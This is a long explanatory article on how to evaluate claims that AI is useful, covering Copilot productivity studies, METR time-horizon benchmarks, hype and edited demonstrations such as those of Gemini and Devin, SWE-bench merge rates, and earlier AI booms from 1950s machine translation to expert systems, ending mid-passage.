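# Why people distrust claims that AI is useful, and how to check such claims

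## What counts as a claim of AI usefulness

A claim of AI usefulness is a statement that an AI system helps people get something done. Vendors make such claims at product launches, executives repeat them to investors, and researchers test some of them. The claims differ greatly in strength. A capability claim is that the system can do a certain task, while a productivity claim is that people or firms get more done for the same effort when they use it. People easily confuse the two in public debate. As a result, practitioners, who must decide whether to use AI in their own work or organisation, may buy a system for its productivity gains when they only have evidence of its capability.

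GitHub Copilot is a good specimen, because people have made nearly every kind of claim about it. Copilot is an AI coding assistant: as a programmer types, it suggests the next lines, and the programmer accepts or ignores them. GitHub, a Microsoft company that hosts software projects, opened it to a limited group in June 2021 and to everyone a year later. Here are five claims about it, each stronger than the one before:

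1. Copilot can write usable code.
2. A programmer with Copilot finishes a coding task sooner.
3. A programmer with Copilot produces more over a month or a year.
4. A firm whose programmers use Copilot earns more.
5. The economy grows because of tools like Copilot.

### From a coding task to the economy

Copilot's ability to write usable code is hard to dispute. In *Sea Change in Software Development*, Dohmke, Iansiti and Richards (2023) examined the records of 934,533 users and found that they accepted nearly 30% of Copilot's suggestions. But the acceptance rate leaves out the time programmers spent reading the rest, so it doesn't show that anyone finished sooner.

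A speedup is the reduction in the time a task takes when people may use AI, so measuring it requires timing them. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) hired freelance programmers to write a small web server. Among those who finished, the ones with Copilot took 71 minutes on average and the ones without it took 161, a speedup of 55.8%. The same result means 2.3 times as many servers per hour, and headline writers tend to mix up the two figures.

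A month of work includes much more than writing small web servers. Suppose a programmer spends two hours of an eight-hour day on the sort of code that Copilot speeds up, and the rest on meetings, reading other people's code and debugging. Cutting those two hours by 55.8% frees about 67 minutes, or 14% of the day. The share of time spent on such code varies a lot between jobs. Not all the freed time goes into more work, either. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) splits the effect of AI into extra output and on-the-job leisure, and concludes that time savings overstate the gain in output.

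Studies of Copilot in daily use report gains much smaller than 55.8%. GitHub's own study with the consultancy Accenture found that developers there submitted 8.69% more pull requests (proposed changes to a shared body of code), according to *The Role of GitHub Copilot on Software Development* (2025). Song and colleagues (2023), cited in the review *AI and jobs* (2025), found that open-source projects received 5.9% more code contributions after adopting Copilot, but also spent 8% more time on coordination. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (2025) proposes that the decrease comes from a growing burden of maintenance and technical debt, meaning quick code that someone must repair later.

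These studies measured different things among different people, so the drop from 55.8% to single digits doesn't show exactly how much of the gain on a single task is lost across a whole job. Still, anyone who had used the trial's figure to forecast monthly output would have guessed far too high. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) shows a smaller drop for AI tools in general, with gains on tasks usually between 20% and 60% in controlled studies and between 15% and 30% in most experiments in real workplaces.

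The Copilot figures above don't measure anyone's income, which depends on conditions that have nothing to do with code. More pull requests raise earnings only if customers will pay for what the changes do, or if the firm can deliver the same software with fewer paid hours. If every competitor buys the same assistant, prices may fall and customers keep the gain. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026), an assessment of whether AI is in a financial bubble, notes that AI vendors' share prices may likewise overstate what shareholders will capture if the benefit passes to customers.

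Dohmke and colleagues estimated, by steps that a reader can retrace, that AI coding tools could add $1.5 trillion to the global economy by 2030. They started from the 30% of Copilot's suggestions that users accept. They used that share as a stand-in for the gain in productivity, because programmers who accept more suggestions also report being more productive. They thought 30% was cautious, since other studies had found gains of 46% and 55%. They then applied the 30% gain to the 45 million developers they projected for 2030 and arrived at 15 million additional "effective developers", although 30% of 45 million is 13.5 million. From a consultancy's report on skill shortages, they calculated that each missing skilled worker means a loss of nearly $100,000 in output. Multiplying this by 15 million gave them $1.5 trillion.

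The first step of the inference is the weak one. An acceptance rate is the number of suggestions accepted divided by the number shown, so it doesn't measure time saved. A programmer who accepts three of ten suggestions a day has the same rate as one who accepts three hundred of a thousand.

Economists estimate the gain for the whole economy more carefully, by multiplying three numbers: the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects, the average gain on those tasks, and labour's share of costs. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) these are 19.9%, 175.1% and 57%, which gives a gain of about 20% over ten years. The economist Daron Acemoglu (2025), whose estimate *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises, also combined the share of tasks with the savings on each and found only modest gains. Much of the disagreement is about the gain per task. *Scaling Laws* projects it forward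 by assuming that better models will keep cutting the time a task takes by 8% a year. Acemoglu worries that the evidence on savings comes mostly from tasks that are easy for AI. The *Scaling Laws* calculation also assumes that the economy's mix of tasks stays fixed, which few people on either side expect.

### How researchers test such claims

A **benchmark**, the usual evidence for a capability claim, is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems. Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark run by the ARC Prize Foundation, depend on the test set-up as well as the model. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness (the software that passes tasks to the model and collects its answers) and 99.9% with a different connection. OpenAI highlighted the 99.9% in its announcement.

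People often cite a benchmark from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, when they argue about whether AI is useful. METR pays skilled professionals to do software tasks, records how long each task takes them, and works out the task length at which an AI system succeeds half the time. This length, called the system's 50% time horizon, measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the system works. A system's chance of success can also vary between tasks of the same length. For example, GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, but on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

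METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* states that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate all jobs. The people METR timed started each task without prior context, like new hires, and a professional who knows the project would get much further in eight hours. The tasks are mostly programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can check the answers, whereas most jobs involve other people and results that no program can score. Some executives still read METR's chart as evidence of such automation. According to The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), chief executives have radically changed strategy because AI might eventually replace whole departments.

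A **randomised trial** is an experiment in which chance decides who, or which task, gets the tool. Peng and colleagues randomly assigned 95 freelancers, 45 to work with Copilot and 50 without. If the freelancers had chosen for themselves, the more eager or skilled ones might have picked Copilot, and nobody could have separated the tool's effect from their skill. Random assignment shows whether the tool caused a difference, but only in the trial's setting. In this trial, the freelancers did one toy task under strong pressure to hurry, with pay falling from $160 for finishing within half an hour to $20 for taking more than two and a half hours. Nobody had to maintain the code afterwards, and Peng and colleagues did not examine its quality.

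A **selection effect** is a distortion that arises when the people or tasks in a study differ from those outside it. Most of Copilot's first users, during the limited preview, were probably Microsoft and GitHub employees and volunteers who maintained popular projects. Their results are a poor guide to how useful Copilot would be to a reluctant programmer at a bank.

Random assignment does not fully remove the problem, because people can still drop out for their own reasons. Only 70 of the 95 freelancers finished both the task and the survey, 35 in each group, and the comparison of times covers only those who finished. If slow people gave up, the group without Copilot, which lost more people, looks faster than it was, and the true speedup is larger than 55.8%. If some people gave up because Copilot got in their way, the true speedup is smaller.

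A **confidence interval** is the range of effect sizes reasonably compatible with the data. In the Copilot trial, the 95% interval for time saved runs from 21% to 89%. People took 161 minutes without the tool, so the interval corresponds to between about 18 and 127 minutes with it. The trial is therefore good evidence that Copilot saved time on this task but weak evidence of how much. Peng and colleagues also found that the Copilot group was 7 percentage points more likely to complete the task, but that interval runs from 11 points less likely to 25 points more likely, so the trial doesn't show whether Copilot helped anyone finish who otherwise would not have.

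Intervals can get very wide at the edge of what a benchmark can measure. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) put the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, and attributed the width to a shortage of very long tasks. An interval also covers only the uncertainty the analyst included. METR's analysis treats the human time for each task as exactly known. When ErnestScribbler (2026) dropped that assumption in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, the intervals became 14% wider. A systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual spread between people, would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The speed at which horizons double barely changed, so the trend is more certain than any single horizon estimate.

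### Three things a person may distrust

People who say they do not believe claims about AI may doubt the tool's output, the person making the claim, or predictions about AI's future. Each doubt calls for a different kind of check.

Doubting AI output is a normal part of working with it. Copilot users reject about 70% of its suggestions and keep using it. They can benefit from suggestions without trusting them, as long as they can judge each one faster than they could write the line themselves. In the GitHub data, the most active fifth of developers accepted 26.2% of suggestions, and the least active fifth accepted 31.9%. This fits the idea that people with more practice are choosier, but it may also mean that their work is harder to predict.

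People distrust claimants who stand to gain from what they claim. Dohmke was GitHub's chief executive when he co-wrote the $1.5 trillion estimate, and of the four people who ran the Copilot trial, two worked at GitHub and one at Microsoft. A stake in a claim does not make it wrong. Although both the trial and the estimate came from the vendor, the trial deserves more credit because it used random assignment and automatic time stamps, which work equally well whoever runs the trial.

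A claimant's stake matters most when the claimant picks the comparison. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for the model, advertises "significant efficiency gains in real knowledge-work tasks". The evidence is a simulation in which Astra needs about 40 minutes per task and OpenAI's previous model about 75. The comparison doesn't include people, so it doesn't show a practitioner how much time her staff would save.

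Forecasts of AI progress have been both too low and too high. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon on METR's software tasks would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March the figure for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, and she wrote that her forecasts already felt much too conservative. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that forecasts are too high for work outside the benchmark. He calculates that, at an 80% success rate, the task lengths people extrapolate from METR's chart are 33 times as long as those OpenAI records in its internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. Cotra and Naam can both be right, since she was forecasting a benchmark and he was looking at work inside companies.

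A programmer can hold all three doubts and still use Copilot every day. She reads each suggestion before accepting it, discounts the $1.5 trillion figure because GitHub sells Copilot, and doesn't plan around what next year's model might do.

### The position in late 2026

AI agents, systems that carry out work of many steps with little supervision, now often finish software tasks that take a skilled person a day. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the newest, GPT-6 Astra and its peers, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, based on METR's November 2026 chart. Agents do worse where success is a matter of judgment. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's staff asked models to design new tests of AI systems and found none of the designs useful. Measured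 effects on most firms are small. *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (NBER, 2026) summarizes a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, 89% of whom reported no effect on labour productivity over the previous three years. The survey closed in January 2026, before the strongest of these agents existed.

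## How expectations about a technology form and inflate

People form expectations about a technology long before anyone can measure what it does for them. Some come from hype, which is promotion that raises expectations beyond what anyone has shown, but many start as honest guesses by hopeful engineers. The **sociology of expectations** is the study of how such guesses, once they circulate, change what people build, fund and buy.

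### From promise to requirement

Van Lente (1993), in *Promising technology*, argued that people turn promises about a technology into requirements for it. In the early 1990s he followed engineers who worked on membranes, materials that filter liquids and gases. They kept asking about their competitors, such as what Shell was planning, what Japan was funding, and how far the companies in California had got, although the usual account is that engineers find a problem and solve it. Firms took up membranes because other firms seemed to be doing so, and every newcomer made the field look more real. One interviewee took van Lente's own research as a sign that membranes must matter.

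The **promise-requirement cycle** that came out of this work has four steps:

1. Someone makes a broad promise, which attracts interest.
2. Funders, users and regulators turn the promise into specific requirements.
3. They judge progress against those requirements.
4. The people behind the promise strengthen, qualify or drop it, and the cycle starts again.

The coding agent Devin has been through at least one full hype cycle. The start-up Cognition introduced it in March 2024 as the first AI software engineer. A user describes a task, and Devin plans it, writes the code, runs it and tries to fix the errors. The promise appealed to employers of programmers, and by the end of April investors had valued the company at about $2 billion.

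Nobody can check whether a program "is a software engineer", so the promise had to be turned into something testable. Cognition chose the first test itself, SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports and feature requests from open-source projects. Devin resolved 13.86% of the issues it tried, compared with 1.96% for the best earlier system working without help. Buyers needed Devin to finish jobs in their own code, which was harder. In January 2025, the research lab Answer.AI reported that it had given Devin 20 tasks, with three successes, 14 failures and three unclear results.

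Progress was fast by the first requirement. In August 2025, when METR's *Research Update* (2025) appeared, the best models were passing 70% to 75% of SWE-bench Verified, a subset of SWE-bench that people had checked for faulty tasks. The requirement then changed. In June 2026 Cognition released its own benchmark, FrontierCode. The maintainers of open-source projects, who decide which changes go in, wrote its grading criteria. According to *Introducing FrontierCode*, a solution passes only if it meets every criterion that a maintainer would require before accepting it.

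Cognition has since both strengthened and qualified its promise. Anthropic's customer story *Working at the frontier* reports that Cognition trusts the model Claude Fable 5 to work through the night, whereas earlier models drifted or left subtle bugs in jobs they had technically finished. But Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) calls agentic software engineering "far from solved", because models struggle to infer what users want and people have to step in. The new version of the benchmark sets stricter criteria, which become the next round of requirements.

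The cycle accurately describes what happened to Devin, but it is a weak basis for forecasting because its fourth step would have fitted whether Cognition had strengthened, qualified or abandoned its promise. Critics of the sociology of expectations similarly complain that it doesn't explain why some expectations fulfil themselves and others fade.

### What hype does for the people who use it

Hype survives partly because it is useful. Drawing on van Lente's later work, *After Hype* (Pollock and Williams, 2026) lists legitimacy, direction and coordination among its uses. Hype provides legitimacy because a manager can spend money on an unproven technology without looking reckless when everyone else is talking about it. It provides direction by showing engineers which of many possible designs the field expects to win. It helps coordination because investors, suppliers and customers can prepare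 for the same product before it works. For example, if people are talking about agents that finish whole tasks, a software firm can start writing the permissions and tests that such agents will need.

In return, promise makers take on an obligation. Logue and Grimes (2022), whom Pollock and Williams cite, call hype a "short-term resource but long-term risk", since audiences eventually expect delivery. How much audiences expect depends on the words chosen. Resolving 14% of real software issues is impressive for a research prototype but disappointing for an employee. Cognition invited people to judge Devin as an employee by calling it an engineer.

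Bakker and Budde (2012), also cited in *After Hype*, distinguish promise makers from selectors. Promise makers are the innovators and entrepreneurs who build a technology or promote a particular future for it. Selectors are the investors, buyers and industry analysts who decide which promises get money or endorsement. How far hype spreads depends largely on how carefully selectors check those promises. But selectors don't stay neutral for long. An investor who has bought shares in an AI company wants others to believe in it, and a manager who has paid for 5,000 licences has to defend the purchase to her board.

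Attention also depends on how easily people can picture a technology. In the 1980s industrial robots dominated press coverage and policy debate about automation. Programmable logic controllers, the rugged computers that switch factory machines on and off according to sensor readings, got far less attention, although their effect on factories was arguably larger. Journalists and ministers could see what a robot might replace because it resembles a worker, whereas a controller is a box in a cabinet and its appearance doesn't show what it does.

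Dull technologies also get less attention because their vendors have less room to exaggerate. Most are improvements to something buyers already own, from a supplier they already know, so buyers can check the claims. A practitioner who relies on publicity will therefore hear most about the products whose claims are hardest to check. Like the robot, an AI system that talks and has a first name attracts more attention than one that matches invoices to orders, regardless of which saves more time.

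### A managed business or a deception

Pollock and Williams argue that hype, which was uncontrolled in the dotcom boom of the late 1990s, has become a managed business. They spent more than a decade observing industry analysts, whose firms advise companies on which technology to buy. There are now more than 1,000 such firms, and the three largest, Gartner, Forrester and IDC, share more than half of a $10 billion market. Analysts rank vendors, name new product categories and plot technologies on charts such as Gartner's hype cycle, a curve of rising, falling and recovering expectations. Vendors have responded by hiring specialists in "analyst relations" to coach them for briefings with analysts. There are perhaps 10,000 of these specialists worldwide.

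The book's running example is Juvo, a start-up that used records of mobile-phone top-ups to give people without bank accounts a financial identity. Juvo projected that this could add $250 billion to global GDP. Analysts couldn't tell whether it sold credit scoring, financial infrastructure or mobile analytics, and a product without a category is easy to overlook. Juvo's analyst relations advisers proposed a new category, Financial Identity as a Service. Analysts endorsed it, an article in *Forbes* followed, and Mastercard helped build the market.

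Pollock and Williams call this "tamed hype". Analysts do some checking, by pressing vendors for evidence and looking for customers who can vouch for the product. They have a reason to be right, because most of their revenue comes from buyers. But Pollock and Williams accept that analysts can't know in advance whether a promise will come true, so analysts judge whether it is credible. A vendor can become more credible by finding a better category, as Juvo did, without any new evidence for its $250 billion figure. Advisers also tell vendors to avoid phrases such as "game changer" and "we have no competitors", because analysts distrust them. A buyer who has learned to discount those phrases may be less careful when the same claim is made in sober language.

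The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna take the opposing view in their 2025 book *The AI Con*. They see AI hype mainly as false claims that companies use to sell products that don't do what buyers think, and to justify replacing workers or putting pressure on them. They think the right response is to call it out. Pollock and Williams answer that an unverified claim may still be true. A new technology may be useful before anyone has had time to measure its usefulness, or it may become useful only after its users learn to work with it or many people have it. They propose to study the effects of hype without first deciding whether it is true.

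That method is reasonable for sociologists but doesn't help a buyer much, because a buyer needs to know whether the claim is true. Bender and Hanna do ask this, but "mainly false" has become a poor description of claims about what AI can do. GPT-6 Astra has helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics, as OpenAI notes on the model's launch page, and few people would have believed that promise in 2023. There is less evidence for claims about productivity.

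Separating claims about the future from claims about the past narrows the disagreement. A vendor cannot prove what its product will do next year, and a wrong prediction is not a lie. But the vendor already knows what the product did in a recorded session, so a false account of that session can be a lie.

### Edited demonstrations

On 6 December 2023 Google released a six-minute video of its new AI model, Gemini. A person draws a duck, hides a ball under cups and makes hand gestures, while Gemini appears to watch and comment aloud. Google's staff had given the model still images from the footage and typed their questions, but viewers could easily conclude that Gemini could hold a spoken conversation about live video.

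They had also given it more help than the video showed. On screen, the person silently makes the gestures for rock, paper and scissors, and Gemini names the game. Google's write-up for developers shows that they gave Gemini all three gestures together, with a typed question and a hint that it was a game. In a note under the video, Google disclosed that it had cut the delays and shortened the answers, but did not say that nobody had spoken to the model.

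Google replied that the prompts and answers were real and that the video illustrated what people could build with Gemini. Both statements are fair, but the video was misleading about the product available in December 2023. Gemini could recognise a game from three photographs, but Google did not begin offering live conversation about what a phone's camera sees, as the video had promised, until about 15 months later. Anyone who planned a service around the video would have had to wait.

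Cognition's launch of Devin included a video of it taking on a job from Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers. The job involved running an existing image-recognition model that detects road damage. In the video, Devin installs the software, fixes the errors it hits and produces a report with sample images. The video implied that Devin could already earn money as a freelance programmer.

In April 2024 the programmer Carl Brown used his YouTube channel, Internet of Bugs, to review the video and repeat the work. The client had asked for instructions on how to set the model up on an Amazon cloud server, which Devin did not deliver. Some of the errors that Devin fixed were in files it had written itself. Time stamps on the screen showed Devin's work stretching over more than six hours, while Brown reproduced the result in about 36 minutes. Brown had a slight advantage, because he had seen the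 video and knew what result to aim for. The missing instructions matter more than the difference in time, because they were what the client would be paying for.

A single recording can't show how often a product fails. Devin did get the road-damage model to run, but when Answer.AI tested it on 20 tasks, it succeeded at only three, and a video of any of those three would have looked good. A practitioner who watches a demonstration should ask how many attempts the vendor made, who chose the task, and how long a competent person would have needed.

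### Selected benchmarks

Benchmarks are harder to stage than videos, but vendors choose which ones to put first. OpenAI begins its case for GPT-6 Astra with scores of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 100% on the security benchmark ExploitBench. A sentence later, it describes the model as handling "the most demanding professional work with unmatched speed, accuracy, and judgment". Readers can easily take the scores as evidence for that description, although neither benchmark measures how well a model does a professional's job.

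Cognition measured the same model at 42.8% on FrontierCode 2.0, which grades work by maintainers' standards. Both kinds of figure can be accurate. A score near 100% shows that a model has mastered one kind of problem, but it leaves little room for a better model to score higher. The lower score is more informative for someone buying a coding tool, because the tasks resemble their own and the score still leaves room for improvement.

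### Code that passes tests and code that people accept

For two years the benchmark SWE-bench Verified was the usual evidence that AI could do a programmer's work. AI companies regularly cited it to show progress, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. Its 500 tasks come from 12 open-source projects. In each task, the model gets the code as it stood before a fix and a description of the problem, and writes a patch, according to the research group Epoch AI. A program then runs the tests that failed until the original fix, and the tests that already passed and must still pass. A score of 60% means that 60% of the patches passed both sets of tests, but people often took it to mean that AI could deal with 60% of a project's issues.

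METR checked that inference twice. In the *Research Update*, an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the human-written tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its pull requests and judged that none could be merged without changes. The four that had passed the human-written tests all lacked adequate tests of their own, and most had poor documentation or formatting.

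The code can still save time. METR's staff estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix each of those four pull requests, while maintainers had taken about 78 minutes to do the tasks from scratch. Using the agent's code would save about 52 minutes, minus the time a programmer spends instructing the agent and reading its code. Four pull requests are too few for a reliable average, but they show how an agent can succeed on a benchmark and still save only part of the work.

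In a second, larger check, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests without knowing who or what had written them. They would not have merged roughly half of those that passed the tests. Some of the code was verbose or ignored the project's conventions, and some broke something else or failed to solve the problem.

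The maintainers who reviewed for METR approved only 68% of a set of human-written patches that the projects had already merged. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 68%, so a model with 34% approval scored 50%. After this adjustment, approval was still 24 percentage points below the test score on average.

METR cautions that the agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer would revise the code after review. Better instructions might fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. However, the maintainers had agreed to overlook missing tests, which favoured the AI.

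Some reports of METR's study left out these qualifications. The maintainers in the study could either accept a patch or request changes, but The Decoder's headline described the second option as "rejected by real developers", which made the AI look worse than METR had found. Tessl, a company that sells tools for coding agents, wrote in a blog post that approval was "about 24% lower" than the test score, but METR had found a gap of 24 percentage points. If 60% of patches pass the tests and maintainers approve 36%, for example, the gap is 24 points but approval is 40% lower, so Tessl's wording made the AI look better than METR had found. AI companies' staff also sometimes exaggerate results on social media. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive said that GPT-5 had solved open Erdős problems, when it had found the answers in published papers.

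Tests can also reject AI solutions that work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that programmers write tests to confirm one particular change, so a different but correct solution may fail. METR checked for this by showing maintainers patches that had failed the tests, and found a wrongly rejected solution for one of 27 issues. On SWE-bench Verified, at least, errors in the scores mostly favoured the AI.

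The newest figures on acceptable code come from FrontierCode 2.0, published on 27 October 2026. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 45.5%, ahead of GPT-6 Astra's 42.8%. They had scored 54.6% and 53.3% on FrontierCode 1.1, which had smaller tasks and less strict criteria. A solution gets zero if it fails a blocking criterion and otherwise gets a weighted score for how many criteria it meets, so these percentages are not merge rates. Cognition sells Devin and so has a stake in how people measure coding agents, but the new version was unfavorable to its own model, SWE-2, which dropped from 50.0% to 23.9%.

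How good code has to be depends on the project. One commenter on *Are LLMs not getting better*, a LessWrong post about METR's data, doubted that a huge professional project would merge most of his AI-written pull requests. On his one-person project, he merges them all automatically and deals with problems later because that is faster. For him, a test score may be a better guide than a maintainer's judgment.

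A maintainer's approval doesn't prove that code works either. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) measured 30 changes that coding agents had written to make software faster and that maintainers had merged. It confirmed the improvement in 18 and found no significant gain, or a slowdown, in nine. Of the 28 merged fixes whose tests the study could check, 17 came with tests that also passed on the old, slow code, so passing those tests did not show that the new code was faster.

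## How earlier AI booms rose and collapsed

Long before Devin, AI systems impressed people on small tasks and then disappointed those who paid for larger work. This happened with machine translation in the 1950s and 1960s, British AI research around 1970, expert systems in the 1980s and IBM's Watson in the 2010s. Most of the demonstrations were genuine, but people wrongly expected systems that succeeded at a narrow task to succeed at open-ended work too.

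### Machine translation, 1954 to 1966

On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an operator who knew no Russian typed Russian sentences onto punch cards, and an IBM 701 computer printed them in English. IBM had prepared the demonstration with linguists from Georgetown University. The New York Times put it on the front page. Plumb (1954) reported in *Russian is turned into English by a fast electronic translator* that IBM's Cuthbert Hurd expected to have a machine designed for translation within three to five years. The Georgetown linguists expected to have finished their side of the work by then.

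The program had 250 Russian words and six rules of grammar. A code on each word told the computer when to swap it with its neighbour, when to add or drop an English word, and which of several meanings to choose. Plumb saw no foreseeable limit to the vocabulary, noting that the computer could store about a million words when Webster's largest dictionary had 600,000 entries. But the difficulty was that most common words have several meanings. Linguists who choose the 250 words and the test sentences can avoid nearly all the awkward words. Hutchins (2004), in *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954*, concludes that this small experiment led people to expect high-quality automatic translation in the near future.

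The American government spent about $19.8 million on the research over roughly the next ten years. The Defense Department paid $11.9 million of it, the National Science Foundation $6.6 million and the CIA $1.3 million. For comparison, the government spent about $13 million a year on all the translation it used.

In October 1963 the three agencies asked for an outside review, and the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee, or ALPAC, first met in April 1964 under John Pierce of Bell Laboratories. Its report, *Language and Machines* (National Academy of Sciences, 1966), defined machine translation as producing useful text without a human translator or editor. By that definition, nobody had yet machine-translated general scientific text. Georgetown tried in 1962, after eight years of work, but had to bring in editors. The edited translation took slightly longer than an ordinary human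 one and cost more.

ALPAC drew on a study of whether readers could use machine translations. People who read Russian physics papers in raw machine translation scored 29% lower on comprehension and read 21% more slowly than people who read human translations. When an editor had corrected the machine translation, comprehension was still 13% lower.

Correcting machine translations saved translators no time on average either. ALPAC had 23 of them translate one text and correct a machine translation of another. The speeds in its appendix average about 8.8 words a minute for both tasks. The four fastest translators were all slower at correcting, while one of the slowest was twice as fast. The sample was small and the texts differed, but the result gave the Air Force little reason to pay $36 per thousand words for edited machine translation when outside contractors charged $33.

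The committee also printed recent output beside sentences from the 1954 demonstration, and the older sentences were easier to read. An Air Force system had translated the Russian for "cells of different tissues" as "cages of different fabrics", because Russian uses the same word for cell and cage, and the same word for tissue and fabric. The committee called the early results "deceptively encouraging".

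ALPAC saw "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". It recommended that the government keep funding research on language and computers as science, without expecting it to produce practical translation. It also argued that the United States had more translators than work for them, so even a good machine would serve a small market.

The ALPAC review probably hastened a decline in machine translation funding that had already begun. Nelson (1967) reported soon after the review that the agencies had already been cutting for four or five years. The spending figures partly support him. Air Force funding fell from $1.5 million in 1959 to under $0.6 million in 1962, though it jumped to $2 million in 1964 before falling again. The Scientist's *Machine Translation Resurrected* instead describes an abrupt cutoff, with no further attention from the National Science Foundation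 until 1985.

The committee never called the goal impossible, and it printed the view of Victor Yngve, a researcher at MIT, that fully automatic translation would one day be feasible and economical, but that nobody could say when. Google Translate launched in 2006, 40 years after the report, and in 2016 Google said it was translating more than 100 billion words a day. It learned from huge collections of text that people had already translated, rather than building on the Georgetown rules. Researchers in the 1960s had neither the data nor the computers to do this.

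A less ambitious tool was useful sooner. At the German armed forces' translation agency in Mannheim, a computer printed a glossary of the technical terms in each document, in order of appearance. In a small trial that ALPAC described, translators took 66% more time on average without the glossary and made more errors.

### British AI and the Lighthill report

British funders were paying for research with a broader goal, machines with general intelligence. When the mathematician James Lighthill surveyed the field in 1972, respected scientists wrote to him that an all-purpose intelligence with human-scale knowledge might arrive in the 1980s, and that machines might surpass human intelligence by 2000.

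The money came from the Science Research Council, the main public funder of British university science. A large grant from the Council had helped to set up Edinburgh's Department of Machine Intelligence and Perception in the 1960s. By the early 1970s the Council was worried that AI research was not delivering what its advocates had promised, as Bushell (2025), in *Brain boxes*, recounts, and the main centres wanted money for expensive American computers. The Council's chairman asked Lighthill, who had never worked in AI, for an independent view. The review itself was cheap. Lighthill worked on it for 39 days and charged £491.40, according to Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*

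In the *Lighthill Report*, Lighthill (1973) compared 25 years of AI results with what had been promised and with what ordinary engineering had achieved in the same period. He divided the field into advanced automation, computer models of the brain and mind, and a "bridge" between them that he called building robots. He found respectable progress in automation and brain research, although less than people had hoped, but he thought the bridge was failing.

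His main technical explanation was the **combinatorial explosion**, the rapid growth in the number of possibilities as a problem gets larger. If a program plans by trying every sequence of moves, with ten choices at each step, it has 100,000 sequences to check for five steps and ten billion for ten. Programs avoided this problem only when programmers gave them detailed human knowledge about one narrow kind of problem. Chess programs, for example, relied on human judgments of what makes a position good, and still played only as well as an experienced amateur.

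A program by Terry Winograd of MIT had recently revived optimism about AI. It could hold a conversation in English about coloured blocks on an imaginary table, move them on command, and ask for clarification when a command was ambiguous. Lighthill admired the work, but a large computer had been just sufficient for a slow conversation about blocks, and he expected the combinatorial explosion to make the same methods fail on any much wider subject.

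The Council printed several replies in the same volume. The psychologist Stuart Sutherland argued that the "bridge" was basic research with its own aim of finding the general principles behind intelligent behaviour. He added that the failure of wild forecasts had no bearing on the merit of researchers' achievements. This is a good defence of the science, but a weaker answer to a funder who has to decide how far to trust the next forecast.

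Donald Michie, founder of the Edinburgh group, objected to how Lighthill gathered his evidence. Lighthill had listed leading American researchers among his sources but had read their work without asking for their opinions. Michie also thought Lighthill had misunderstood robots, which researchers used to test theories, as aircraft engineers use wind tunnels.

John McCarthy of Stanford, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", disputed Lighthill's comparison of AI with ordinary engineering. Lighthill had praised automatic landing systems for aircraft, which used no AI. In *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, McCarthy pointed out that these systems rely on radio signals and a clear, straight runway. A machine that had to find an unprepared dirt strip and avoid the cows on it would need AI. But he also conceded that much AI work had the "look ma, no hands" disease, in which someone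 got a computer to do something new and published the fact without explaining which mechanism had made it work. He wanted inventors of general methods to express their hopes more cautiously.

Some of the experts agreed with Lighthill on most points, including Christopher Longuet-Higgins, who worked at Edinburgh himself, and the Cambridge computer scientist Roger Needham. But the review was less independent than it looked. Agar shows from the archives that the Council steered Lighthill early on, and Lighthill had believed throughout his career that the best research is tied to practical problems.

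According to Bushell, funding for basic AI research in Britain dried up quickly, and the academic establishment's loss of confidence lasted almost a decade. Lighthill's report added to existing trouble at Edinburgh, where quarrels over administration and access to computers had already split the department. Work there continued, and the university opened a Department of Artificial Intelligence in 1974, the year after the report, according to its *A Short History of the Antecedents of the School of Informatics*. In 1982 Needham, who had sided with Lighthill, co-wrote a review that recommended better staffing and facilities for AI at Edinburgh.

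Lighthill's predictions were good for the 20th century but poor after it. He thought it unrealistic to expect general systems that learn for themselves before 2000, and none appeared. But he also called handwriting recognition "completely out of reach" and the money spent on recognising ordinary speech wholly wasted, and phones can now recognise both. He expected progress to come from ever more specialised knowledge of each problem, but the systems that eventually succeeded used general methods trained on large amounts of data.

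### Expert systems in the 1980s

An **expert system** is a program that stores a specialist's knowledge as rules and applies them to a case. The best known was XCON, which checked orders for the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). DEC sold its machines as collections of parts, and an order could easily leave out a cable or a power supply. DEC had tried and failed to solve the problem with conventional programs before John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University began work on XCON in 1978.

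XCON worked in a loop:

1. It held the customer's order in memory as a list of facts.
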